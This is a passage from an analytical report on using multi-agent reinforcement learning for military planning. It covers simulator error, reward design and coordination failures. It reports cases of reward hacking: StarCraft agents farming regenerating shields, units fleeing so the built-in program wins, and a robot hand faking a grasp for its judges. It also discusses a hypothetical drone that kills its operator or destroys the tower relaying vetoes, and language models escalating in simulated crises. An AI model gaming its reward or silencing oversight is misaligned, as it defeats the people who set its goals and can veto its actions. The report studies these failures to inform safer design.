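| Clutter and noise | 1 | 3 |
| Chance in the results of actions | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 2 |
| Stakes | 0 | 3 |

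StarCraft and military planning are rated equal on size, interlocking parts and hidden information, the features people usually have in mind when they call StarCraft a good stand-in for war. Planning is rated harder on everything else except speed. Staffs plan over hours or days, which also weakens the Army laboratory's motive a little. They could still use the help, though. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20 to 40 per cent of air sorties changed between conception and execution and had to be replanned.

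These ratings are judgements. Walsh and colleagues also score how well each AI technique suits each problem, with some odd results. For chess, they give 85 to alpha-beta pruning, a decades-old search technique, and 33 to AlphaZero, which plays much better. They argue that real applications need systems that people can explain and check. The ratings in the table don't depend on those scores.

Officers who manage sensors work with an enemy order of battle, identification rules and special instructions that change daily, whereas the rules of chess are the same in every game. In their technical volume, Walsh and colleagues suggest asking how long past tactics and learning take to go out of date. In their example, this takes at least two weeks but probably not more than a month.

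Games also allow unlimited repetition, because a game is its own simulator. Straka and colleagues rebuilt Generals.io to run faster, then checked their copy by replaying 10,000 ranked games from the public server. The copy matched the original on every square at every turn. Nobody can run that check on a model of a campaign, because there is no original to replay. For personnel recovery, planners have a few dozen historical cases, and staffs don't routinely record the results of their planning. Existing military simulators model physics better than they model adversary behavior. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

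Some military tasks have goals as clear as those of a game. Planning a Tomahawk missile's route and leading a small unit both scored 0 for how unclear their goals are, the same as chess, and the planners of an air attack have a ranked list of targets. Goals are less clear in staff planning and intelligence work.

A real enemy can also bring a new type of jammer, mine a ford or pay a farmer to report on passing vehicles, whereas Niemeijer could try any strategy but could not add a piece to the board. The policy gets no practice against such a move if the simulator cannot represent it. Walsh and colleagues write in their summary that game-playing programs exploit regularity, which nature and the adversary break in military tasks.

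Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that the resemblance fails at a deeper level because command requires abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Machine learning is inductive, generalising from past cases, and they hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. The Stratego agent Ataraxos casts some doubt on this argument. It has a network that estimates which hidden pieces would best account for what the opponent has done, and it plans on that basis, which is at least close to abduction. But it chooses among arrangements of known pieces, whereas a commander may have to think of an explanation that nobody has listed, such as that the enemy's retreat is real because its fuel convoy took the wrong road. The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, because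 an agent trained this way can weigh only the explanations its simulator can generate.

### From one wrong number to a bad decision

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. In the formal model, the simulator has its own starting conditions $b_0$, transition probabilities $T$ and observation probabilities $O$. Training aims to produce a policy $\pi$ with a high $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$, the average return under those assumptions, but the commander needs a high $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$, the average return in operations. If the simulator is wrong somewhere, a policy can score well in simulation and badly in operations.

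In the earlier example of the three vehicles at the river, suppose the programmers copied the radio range of 5 kilometres from the manufacturer's brochure, but the real range in this wooded valley is 2 kilometres. Vehicle A scouts from a hill 4 kilometres from the northern ford, where vehicle B waits for a warning.

Suppose that an enemy team covers the ford 60 per cent of the time, that A spots it in nine cases out of ten, and that B is lost if it crosses under fire. In the simulator every warning arrives. If B hears nothing, the chance that the enemy is there is

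$$P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4} \approx 0.13$$

With a reward of +10 for a vehicle that gets across and −10 for a vehicle lost, crossing after silence earns about $0.87 \times 10 - 0.13 \times 10 = +7.4$ on average, while waiting earns 0. Over thousands of battles, training strengthens the habit of crossing when the radio is silent.

In the field, A sees the anti-tank team and sends its warning, but the warning doesn't reach B. No warning could reach B at 4 kilometres, so B learns nothing from the silence and the risk is still 60 per cent. B crosses anyway, even though crossing is now worth $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$, which is worse than staying put.

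This failure occurs even though the sensors have no noise, no enemy is tampering with the radio, and the software works exactly as it did in training. Training made the error more harmful because, with a simulated 5-kilometre radio, vehicles that spread out see more of the far bank and score higher. The policy therefore learns to put the scout at distances where the simulator is wrong. Setting the range too low would have done less harm, because the warnings would still have arrived, although the vehicles would have stayed closer together than necessary and missed some opportunities.

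More testing in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, since crossing would score +7.4 there every time. An officer who read the plan might also miss it, because putting a scout on a hill and having a vehicle wait for its warning sounds like sensible tactics. Once B is across and has heard from nobody for ten minutes, it is in a situation that never came up in training, so there is little reason to trust its next decision.

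### What air combat simulators leave out

Published work on air combat contains many simplifications of this kind. Pierron and Lahire group the limits that researchers themselves report under four headings.

Of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's table, 11 use no radar. Several others let each aircraft see its opponent perfectly and use radar only to lock on and guide missiles. Pierron and Lahire argue that better sensor models make policies more meaningful for real use, because agents can then learn tactics that depend on detection ranges and blind spots.

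Many studies pit identical aircraft against each other in equal numbers, and many simulate only combat within visual range. Their results are weak evidence of how a learned policy would perform with a mixed force of crewed fighters and cheap drones, or when outnumbered.

*Communications.* Many studies assume perfect or nearly perfect communication between teammates. In one exception, aircraft can communicate only with teammates within 6,000 feet (under 2 kilometres). Real forces also face interference and intermittent links, and sometimes choose not to transmit. Pierron and Lahire conclude that researchers have yet to evaluate these algorithms under degraded or contested communications.

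*Computation.* Detailed flight physics runs on ordinary processors, so adding graphics processors speeds up only the learning. For the AlphaDogfight contest, Lockheed Martin's team used a machine with 64 processors and 8 graphics cards. The policy that chose among tactics took up to a week to train, and the manoeuvring policies took nearly a month. Another group needed 18 to 21 days to train each type of agent. These times are for combat between only two aircraft. If tactical knowledge becomes outdated within a month, as in the example from Walsh and colleagues, a policy that takes a month to train could be outdated by the time it is ready.

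The amount of computation needed also makes the other three problems harder to fix, because better radar models, mixed forces and unreliable radios all require more calculation per simulated second.

Secrecy also makes sensors hard to simulate accurately. The range at which a military radar detects a given aircraft and the radar's behaviour under jamming are normally classified. University researchers therefore have to work from public figures or guesses. They cannot find out how wrong these are, and better algorithms do not solve this problem. Some groups use closed simulators with more detailed models, but outsiders cannot check the assumptions. Only 6 of the 22 studies have published their code. A defence ministry can put the true values for its own radars into a simulator, but its figures for the enemy's radars are still intelligence estimates. It also has good reasons not to publish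 what it learns.

### Broad and narrow uses

Air combat is still near the bottom of the tactical level. Bunch and colleagues looked at command at the operational level, where the hoped-for gains are larger. They were interested in "broad" applications, meaning large processes with many steps that lead to a few important decisions by a commander.

Bunch and colleagues found that the difficulties grow with the breadth of the application, because a broader application needs more training data and a larger simulation, and it is harder to define precisely what the agent should learn. The department may be unable to supply enough data for anything beyond fairly narrow uses. The literature offers many remedies for single difficulties, but they found none that would address all those a broad application is likely to have. They also expect trust to limit the size of applications, because officers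 can judge a recommendation about a process that people already carry out, but not about one too large for people to evaluate.

RAND advises starting with narrow systems for smaller problems and using the incremental gains to build towards broader systems. This is expert judgement, since RAND based the study on scenarios and a workshop and did not train agents on progressively broader problems to see where they failed. But training agents for a duel between two aircraft took weeks, which suggests that agents able to handle a campaign are a long way off.

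RAND recommends a narrow use of learned policies in mission planning for uncrewed aircraft. It found that AI usually plans worse routes through air defences than classical optimisation does, but does better when the situation changes. If a new missile site appears in mid-flight, a learned policy can suggest a new route in seconds rather than minutes. Operators review the route, then use the time gained to work out a better plan by their usual methods. This use doesn't assume that RL can plan better than a general, and operators can compare the suggested route with the one their usual methods produce.

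### A plan's score depends on the modelled enemy

Even a simulator that models radios and radars accurately needs an enemy, and the enemy its designers choose can change a plan's score. Vidra found such a change on COA-Bench, a benchmark that the software vendor Anote AI published in September 2026. The friendly side, Blue, had a win rate of 0.920 when the enemy, Red, used a single random response, and 0.820 when Red picked the best of eight. Blue used the same plans in both cases, and nothing else changed.

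A second measure compares the quality of the two plans, where 0.5 means they are equally good. Blue scored 0.516 against a single Red response, 0.498 when Red had two to choose from and 0.479 when it had sixteen. So one extra option for Red turned Blue's small average advantage into a small disadvantage.

The experiment is very small, and the drop in the win rate amounts to five scenarios out of 50. It involved no RL, the scenarios came from five templates, and Vidra warns that the scoring might not hold up under expert review. Red's options were drawn at random and scored on their own effectiveness, cost and risk, not on how well they exploited Blue's plan. An enemy that trained against that plan, like the Red force in Frazer-Nash's software, would probably do more damage. A staff officer can therefore learn little from a figure such as "92 per cent" without a description of the enemy it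 was measured against, including how many options that enemy had.

Vidra also reports an error that shows how easily a model can omit something its builders think it includes. The benchmark's program stored a setting for how a scenario was framed but never used it, so a test of whether framing affected the plans found an effect of exactly zero. The error was easy to find because the program recorded settings and plans separately, but in a large military simulation, a setting that did nothing could go unnoticed for years.

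### Varied training, better simulators, real data

Robotics engineers have made progress on these problems. Their main remedy is *domain randomisation*, varying the simulator's settings during training so that the policy cannot depend on any single value. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), which describes a simulator for small drones, recommends varying mass by 20 per cent either way, thrust by 15 per cent and drag by 30 per cent, with new values for each episode. *AirDreamer* (2026) applies the same approach to drone navigation, because a policy trained on a fixed simulator may fail on a real drone that responds differently.

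It would help at the river too. If the programmers drew the radio range at random between 1 and 6 kilometres for each battle, crossing after silence would be worth only about +0.2 with the scout 4 kilometres away, but about +4 with the scout 2 kilometres away. Training would therefore favour keeping the scout closer, within the radio's true range.

Drone racing provides the best recent evidence that MARL policies trained in simulation can work on real aircraft flying fast and close together. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a racing policy entirely in simulation against varied opponents, including its own earlier versions, then flew it on real 220-gram drones at up to 22 metres a second. In races with three drones flown by the policy and one flown by a five-time Swiss champion, the policy's drones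 completed 92 per cent of the course on average and the champion 58 per cent, though the champion flew only four such races.

The conditions were favourable, however. The drones flew a 75-metre course with seven gates, where a motion-capture system tracked them and each one received the positions and speeds of all its competitors. This removed the problems of sensing and communication that Pierron and Lahire describe. The policy also did worse when the number of drones differed from training. In simulation it completed about 90 per cent of the course in races of four, the number it had trained with, but 56 per cent in races of eight. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) also reports mixed results. Competitive training made the gap between simulated and real flight speed 44.7 per cent smaller than for a comparison policy, but performance against new opponents remained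 hard to predict.

Randomisation works when the designers have thought to vary the right parameter and its true value lies within the range they chose. Drone researchers can check both conditions in test flights. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) tested three kinds of randomisation on drones that fly through narrow gaps, and found that varying the controller's delay settings made no significant difference once the other two were in use. Campaign planners have no such test, and it is much less clear what a 30 per cent change in an enemy general's patience would mean than a 30 per cent change in drag.

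Simulators are quickly getting faster. The version of Generals.io that Straka and colleagues built is about 78 times faster than its predecessor on the same processor, and reaches 42.8 million game turns a second on one graphics card. If builders of flight simulators could achieve anything similar, training for a dogfight would take much less than the current month, and Pierron and Lahire recommend investing in this. Faster simulation would leave more computing time for modeling detailed radars and unreliable radios. Developers would still need the correct values for them, because a policy trained with the wrong radio range can learn the wrong behavior however fast the simulator runs.

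Correct values have to come from the real world. Armed forces can measure radio ranges in the terrain where they expect to fight, and compare simulated exercises with real ones. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones to counter new threats. This is only a plan so far, and a policy that learns from the battlefield also learns from whatever the enemy chooses to show it. Battlefield learning is most plausible for small drones, because a unit may fly hundreds of sorties against the same defences before those defences change. A theatre headquarters might direct one major campaign in a decade, and by the next one the enemy, the weapons and probably the staff will be different.

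## Rewards and the commander's intent

A simulator with accurate radios, accurate radars and a capable enemy can still produce a policy that does the wrong thing if the designers choose the reward poorly. Armies give human subordinates a *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about, so that they can depart from the plan when it no longer serves that purpose. A lieutenant ordered to take a bridge so that supplies can cross it will not demolish the bridge to get rid of its defenders. A policy is trained only to maximize the reward, without any information about why the designers chose it.

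When an agent collects reward without doing the job, researchers call it *reward hacking*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously low. There is a formal definition too, by Skalse and others, which *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) adopts. Call the reward used in training the proxy, and the thing the designers care about the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if, for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

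$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \geq J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

The condition is that no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. This is very demanding, and according to the textbook, most practical rewards fail it to some degree.

### TigerClaw's reward in numbers

The reward for TigerClaw, the Army's riverbed-crossing scenario in StarCraft II, is simple enough to check by hand. Dabholkar and colleagues give +10 for each Blue unit that crosses the riverbed and −10 for each that retreats back over it, plus +10 for each Red unit destroyed and −10 for each Blue unit lost. The two battle outcomes below are invented, and their totals ignore discounting.

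| | Costly advance | Cautious advance |
|---|---|---|
| Blue units across | 10 (+100) | 5 (+50) |
| Blue units lost | 8 (−80) | 0 |
| Red units destroyed | 6 (+60) | 2 (+20) |
| Total | 80 | 70 |

Training would favour the costly advance, but the task force is only meant to open the way for the division's main attack. If it started with ten units, the costly advance leaves two to hold the crossing while the rest of the division passes through. Many commanders would prefer the 70. If they are right, this pair of outcomes is enough to make the reward hackable.

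The ranking also depends heavily on the penalty for a lost unit. If the penalty were 11 points instead of 10, the advance with heavy losses would still score higher, 72 to 70. At 12 points it would score lower, 64 to 70, and at 11.25 the two would tie. A commander would probably find it absurd to be asked whether a platoon is worth 11 or 12 points, yet which of these battles the policy learns to fight depends on that choice.

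### What the sum leaves out

Under this reward, pulling a unit back across the riverbed loses 10 points, the same as having it destroyed. If a platoon on the far bank has a 90 per cent chance of destruction if it stays, staying loses 9 points on average and retreating loses 10. Early in a battle, a surviving platoon can cross again and earn the points back, so retreating may still score higher. Near the end it can't, so leaving the platoon in place scores higher even though it will probably be destroyed. The penalty for retreating is still useful, because without it a unit could go back and forth across the riverbed and collect 10 points each time.

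A unit held in reserve earns no reward while it waits. Commanders keep reserves for surprises, but a scripted defender produces few of them. A policy can learn the value of a reserve only if surprises in the simulated battles are frequent and severe enough that battles fought with a reserve score higher.

*Civilian harm.* None of the four terms refers to civilians. Designers could add a penalty for civilian deaths, but a fixed penalty would fit the law poorly. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated, and that advantage varies with the situation. With a penalty of 50 points per civilian killed, a policy would accept one death in exchange for six Red units, whether those units were about to overrun a town or were already retreating.

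Training maximises average reward, but people making serious decisions tend to give extra weight to the worst case. A commander might reject a plan that usually does slightly better but loses the whole force one time in twenty. *AI Finds A Way* describes two agents, Cicero and Diplodocus, that learned the negotiation game Diplomacy partly by RL, played in ways that human experts considered unusually risky, and left little margin for the worst case.

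Removing the reward for a behaviour may not produce the opposite behaviour either. To encourage Blue to defend on the Fort Irwin map, Dabholkar and colleagues removed the points for crossing ground. The remaining reward depended only on units destroyed and units lost, so an agent could earn just as much by leaving the fort and destroying the attackers elsewhere.

Air combat rewards have similar oddities. In the three-against-three simulations by Selmonaj and colleagues, the commander policy gets +1 when one of its aircraft shoots down an opponent and −1 when one is lost, plus a bonus for choosing targets in favourable positions. The penalty for an aircraft leaving the simulated area is 2 points, twice the penalty for one shot down by the enemy. There is no penalty at this level for shooting down a friendly aircraft. These choices are reasonable for training agents to fight within a bounded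 simulation, but nobody would put them in orders for real pilots.

### When the orders change

Even a perfect reward describes only one mission. In the usual design the policy has no input for orders, so a new mission requires a new reward and more training. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), mostly from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, reviewed 14 algorithms for coordinated manoeuvre and concluded that they were "not suited to perform multiple or changing objectives". Agents would typically need retraining if the mission, the enemy's behaviour, the team's members or their equipment changed. None of the techniques had been shown to work in battles much longer than those used in training, for example battles lasting days after training on ten-hour engagements. The researchers ran no experiments of their own, but they warned that behaviour that is optimal for the old mission could cause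 catastrophic losses in the new one.

Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) have since made progress on this. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, they trained a policy that takes orders as an input. The researchers come from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the Dutch military's academic faculty and Tilburg University. Their policy plays MicroRTS, a stripped-down strategy game on a small grid. Each order has four parts (economy, unit types, military posture and use of workers), and 16 commands combine into 192 possible orders. A second program picks the orders and can change them mid-game without retraining the policy.

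Each command has a test of success measurable in the game, and the system is trained to win while meeting a target success rate of 80 per cent for every command. After training, success rates for the 16 commands ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. The system also did better than a conventional policy with the same training budget against most of the strongest opponents. Against two opponents that neither had met in training, the system won 97 and 34 per cent of games, compared with 55 and 1 per cent for the conventional policy. Each method had only one training run, so luck could account for part of the gap.

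Leenders and colleagues then tested whether the commands had any effect. They froze the policy, took games to the same point, changed one command and compared what happened. With the order to build heavy units, every new unit was heavy, and without it none were. The order to attack did not bring the army closer to the enemy base. On average, the army was 46.3 per cent of the way there with the order and 46.9 per cent without it. Yet the attack command had a recorded success rate of 79 per cent. So did an order to harass the enemy with workers, which also had no measurable effect.

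The attack order was recorded as succeeding 79 per cent of the time, even though it had no effect. The program could issue it only once an army existed, so most of the measurements came from situations where its test was easy to pass. The policy often passed the test for harassment by doing what it would have done anyway. The program that picked the orders also gained little by choosing commands that made no difference, so there were few results to correct them with. An officer who saw only the 79 per cent would think the force obeyed orders to attack.

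A policy that obeys orders can lose by obeying a bad one. Against one opponent, changing the order from light units to heavy ones turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. The 2022 finding therefore no longer holds for every algorithm, at least in a small game and for orders that the designers listed in advance. Any other order would still require new training.

### Loopholes that agents have found

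Reward hacking is well documented in games, including StarCraft II, which the Army uses. *AI Finds A Way* reports two cases from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles that is a standard test for MARL. In one, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Because one faction's shields grow back, the agents learned to stop before killing its units, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them again.

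In the other case, the reward rose during training as it should, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the units run out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and won the fights. The reward graph did not show this, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to record the real measures of success separately from the reward.

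More careful scoring doesn't always help. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back. Bonuses for exploration can also go wrong. In 2024, a programmer rewarded an agent in Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before. It stopped in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing "new" screens. Frazer-Nash's Red force trained with a similar bonus, among other rewards. An agent trained this way could get stuck for the same reason in a military simulation with moving traffic, weather or radar clutter.

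*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes that its authors chose because they were surprising, so they prove that reward hacking happens but not how often. The cases people notice are also the funny ones, whereas a policy that takes 5 per cent more casualties than necessary because of a badly chosen reward weight would look like bad luck.

The most famous military example is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in the UK about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, but whose strikes a human operator could veto. In Hamilton's account, as reported by Navy Times, the drone killed the operator to stop the vetoes and, once it lost points for that, destroyed the communications tower instead. The story spread worldwide as an account of a simulation. On 2 June, the Air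 Force denied that it had run such a simulation, and Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* includes the society's correction, which describes the scenario as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military.

The scenario of a drone attacking its own operator is not evidence about real drones, but it correctly illustrates how rewards can create such an incentive. If each site is worth 10 points and the operator vetoes five strikes out of ten, the drone gains 50 points by silencing the operator. A penalty of 100 points for killing the operator removes the incentive to do that, but not the incentive to destroy the tower that transmits the vetoes. An agent could learn this only in a simulator where the operator and the tower can be destroyed and the vetoes then stop, and it would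 have to discover the tactic by chance during training. A designer could also remove the incentive to silence the operator by awarding points only for approved strikes, though the drone could still gain by faking approval.

### Training to win and the first strike

A reward for winning can favour escalation, even though it looks safer than a list of points because winning is what the commander wants. In a small example game, two sides each choose whether to strike or hold back. A side that strikes while the other holds back gets +1, the other side gets −1, and every other outcome gives both sides 0. In each cell below, Blue's payoff comes first.

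| | Red holds back | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Blue strikes | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Red holds back, Blue gets 1 for striking and 0 for holding back. If Red strikes, Blue gets 0 for striking and −1 for holding back. Striking is better for Blue either way, and the same is true for Red, so two competent learners will both learn to strike.

The game leaves out the cost of the war itself. Suppose that any strike, by either side, costs both of them 5 points:

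| | Red holds back | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 0, 0 | −6, −4 |
| Blue strikes | −4, −6 | −5, −5 |

Adding the penalty makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual restraint and mutual attack are now both stable. If Red holds back, Blue gets 0 for holding back and −4 for striking. If Red strikes, Blue gets −5 for striking and −6 for holding back.

Which of the two comes about depends on what each side expects. If Blue thinks that Red will strike with probability $q$ and the shared cost is $c$, striking is the better choice when

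$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

With a penalty of 5, Blue should hold back unless it is more than 80 per cent sure of an attack, but with a penalty of 1.5 the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. Agents in self-play usually start out acting more or less at random, so each faces an opponent that strikes about half the time. This pushes both towards restraint when the penalty is 5 but towards attack when it is 1.5, even though restraint would be stable once reached.

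A reward for winning can't represent damage that both sides suffer. Blue's lead over Red after a successful first strike is 2 points in both tables, because the 5 points subtracted from each side cancel out. A reward of +1 for victory and −1 for defeat is likewise the same whether the loser's cities, the winner's cities or both are in ruins. This does no harm in Stratego, but in a crisis the shared damage is the main reason not to fight.

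RL agents have behaved this way in games nearly as simple. *AI Finds A Way* describes experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better in any single round by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Agents that learned independently kept betraying each other. When researchers built agents that accounted for how their own moves would change the opponent's learning, these agents discovered tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and betraying only after a betrayal. Agents trained with a later method of this kind also discovered a form of extortion. So the outcome depends on the learning algorithm as well as the payoffs. These experiments did not involve armies, and a real crisis offers many steps between holding back and striking.

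The value of $q$ is a judgement about what the enemy means to do. A policy trained in self-play has in effect learned its estimate by playing against copies of itself. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advise using AI only for narrow questions and leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people. They worry that a system applied to the wrong kind of problem could give leaders bad information and so cause an escalation nobody chose. Their advice is about machine learning in general, but it fits this case well.

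### Escalation by language models

The best-known automated wargames about escalation use language models, so their results are not measurements of MARL policies.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models played the leaders of nations. Every model tended to build up its military in every scenario, even though disarmament was available and improved other measures, such as political stability. Some used nuclear weapons with the stated aim of ending a conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that language models have often responded more aggressively than people in military simulations.

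*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, similar to the strike game above, in which agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. The game ends at the first attack. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. Having more than two players raised the probability of an attack by 16 percentage points. Many of the attacks came early, before the players could have learned much about each other.

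*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found large differences between models in simulated nuclear crises. In open-ended scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 prioritized avoiding escalation over winning, while Anthropic's Claude accepted the risk of escalation in order to win. The hypothesized explanation is that training on human feedback rewards cautious, diplomatic answers, but Claude's training also uses human feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 also twice chose steps just short of all-out nuclear war, and the simulation's rule for accidents then escalated both to all-out war.

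### Guiding the training with doctrine

If designers can't write down everything a commander cares about, they might start the agents off with existing military doctrine. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this approach, which they call MARDOC, in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*. They used a modified map from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where eight marines fight eight others controlled by the game's built-in program, with two hills between the sides. The doctrine is envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention from the front while the other attacks from the side or rear.

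The reward gave 10 points per kill and 200 for winning, and deducted nothing for the team's own losses. Basak and colleagues trained ten policies for each version. The averages at the end were as follows.

| Doctrine supplied | Whom the enemy notices | Battles won | Marines lost, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MARL alone) | Only the group that trips a sensor | 70% | 2.4 |
| Two separate starting positions | Only the group that trips a sensor | 91% | 2.1 |
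| Starting positions and a fixed approach march | Only the group that trips a sensor | 92.5% | 2.8 |
| Two separate starting positions | Both groups | 100% | 1.8 |

Three of the ten policies without doctrine learned to do nothing until time ran out. They won almost no battles and suffered almost no losses, which makes the average loss in the first row misleadingly low. Their training had got stuck; this was not reward hacking, because doing nothing earned very little of the 280 points available. Of the 30 policies with some doctrine, 26 won all their battles, and many learned to lure the enemy past a hill into an ambush.

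Those are good results for so little guidance, but the comparison is incomplete. The version that did best faced an enemy that noticed both groups, and nobody trained a version without doctrine against that enemy. The fair comparison is between the first two rows, with ten policies each. The policies in the third row, which were given more doctrine, won hardly any more often and lost more marines. The enemy was also easy to fool because it chased whichever group had tripped a sensor first.

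More importantly for the commander's intent, MARDOC did not change the reward. Starting the marines in two groups made a good tactic easier to find, but it added no incentive to keep them alive. The low losses were a by-product of winning efficiently. On a map where winning efficiently meant sacrificing one group, the same training would probably have produced a policy that sacrificed it.

### Limits in place of prices

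Another approach is to set limits on some things instead of assigning points to everything. The difference shows in a third invented outcome for the TigerClaw example, in which seven units cross, four are lost and three Red units are destroyed. Before losses are subtracted, this outcome earns 100 points, compared with 160 for the advance with heavier losses and 70 for the cautious one.

A commander who needs at least half of a ten-unit force afterwards might well choose this middle course. No penalty per lost unit will make it the highest-scoring option in training, because the penalty would have to be below 7.5 points for it to beat the cautious advance and above 15 for it to beat the high-loss advance. A limit of four losses rules out the high-loss advance and leaves the middle course as the best of the three.

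Most constrained RL limits average losses. A policy that made the costly advance half the time and the cautious one the other half would lose four units and gain 115 points on average. It would satisfy the limit and outscore the middle course, but it would lose eight units in half of its battles. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to each battle, which makes training harder.

The usual method also brings prices back during training. Leenders and colleagues give each command a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets how much weight the command gets. After each round of training the program adjusts it by

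$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \bar{\rho})$$

where $\tau$ is the target success rate, $\bar{\rho}$ is the recent measured rate and $\eta$ is a small step. If the policy falls short, the weight goes up. This is better than guessing a price, because the program keeps correcting it. But it depends on measuring the right thing, and the attack order that moved nobody had satisfied its constraint almost exactly.

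Truly hard limits restrict which actions the policy can take. A program can remove forbidden orders from the list before the policy chooses, as the TigerClaw agent's software already does with orders it doesn't allow. That would work for "never fire into this area", provided the map marks the area correctly. It works much less well for proportionality, because no single order is forbidden in all circumstances. Runtime assurance applies the same idea during use, with a separate system that overrides the policy.

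### Several objectives

Designers can also keep the objectives separate instead of adding them up. A planning tool could report that one plan gets ten units across, destroys six enemy units and loses eight, while another gets five across, destroys two and loses none. The commander, who knows what the division needs that day, would then choose between them. This approach suits decision support better than direct control, where there may be no time to ask the commander. It also can't show anything the simulator doesn't measure, so a tool without civilians in its model will offer only plans that don't account for them.

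Some missions have stages, such as crossing first, then holding, then withdrawing on a signal. A *reward machine* represents these stages as a small diagram, with a different reward in each and events that lead from one to the next. Withdrawing could lose points during the crossing and earn them after the signal. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested reward machines for military purposes in toy grid worlds and concluded that they needed to be more robust before any critical mission could depend on them. They were vulnerable to noise. If a sensor wrongly reports that the crossing is complete, the agent starts following the next stage's rewards while half the force is still crossing.

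### Asking people which battle went better

Officers can often recognise a bad plan without being able to write a formula that scores it. Developers can use this judgement by showing people pairs of recorded runs and asking which is better. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict the answers, and the policy then trains on those predictions. An officer who preferred runs in which the force kept a reserve or withdrew in time would be teaching the reward model to value those choices, even if no written list of points included them.

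The policy may instead learn to look good to the people judging it. *AI Finds A Way* describes an early experiment in which people judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping an object. Instead of gripping the object, the hand learned to place itself in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Adding visual depth cues solved that particular problem. Officers who watch symbols move on a map see even less than those judges did. They might approve a manoeuvre because it looks like an envelopment, even if it would fail against a real enemy, and they wouldn't see civilians unless someone had added them to the map.

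*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learned rewards, predicts that optimisation will eventually exploit any proxy. It suggests research into countermeasures, including more robust reward models, checks for abnormal behaviour and audits of the human judgements used as data, but none of these is a finished safeguard.

Comparing battles also takes officers' time. Dabholkar and colleagues' better TigerClaw agent trained on about 134,000 battles. If an officer needs five minutes to compare two of them, a thousand comparisons take 83 hours. The reward model must estimate the officer's preferences for the rest, and training will push the policy towards battles that the model overrates. The thousand answers will also reflect the views of whoever gave them. Captains on a course may accept losses that the general in command would not, and a policy trained on their answers can't detect the difference.

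## Failures of coordination among learned agents

A team can fail even when the reward is sound and every agent is competent. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a *coordination failure* as one caused by incompatible choices among the agents, not by any one agent's inability to act well alone. Each agent takes the action it estimates to be best, but the team still misses its shared objective.

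Two vehicles can fail to coordinate even when both are working exactly as designed and no enemy is nearby. This differs from incompetence and from enemy interference. A vehicle that drives into deep water because it never learned to recognise a ford is incompetent, and more training would help it. A vehicle that goes to the wrong ford because the enemy is faking its position signal needs better protection.

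### Two pairs at the river

Suppose two vehicles must cross the river at the same moment without using their radios, and each ford has room for only one. If they choose different fords, both cross and the team earns 20 points. If they choose the same ford, they block each other and the team earns nothing.

| | Second vehicle goes north | Second vehicle goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle goes north | 0 | 20 |
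| First vehicle goes south | 20 | 0 |

Two suppliers each train a pair on this reward. At the start the vehicles choose more or less at random. In supplier A's early runs, the first vehicle happens to go north slightly more often, so the second earns more by going south, which makes north the better choice for the first. Soon the first vehicle always goes north. At supplier B, the first vehicle happens to go south more often early on, and it ends up always going south. Both pairs now earn 20 points every time, and the reward does not favour either arrangement.

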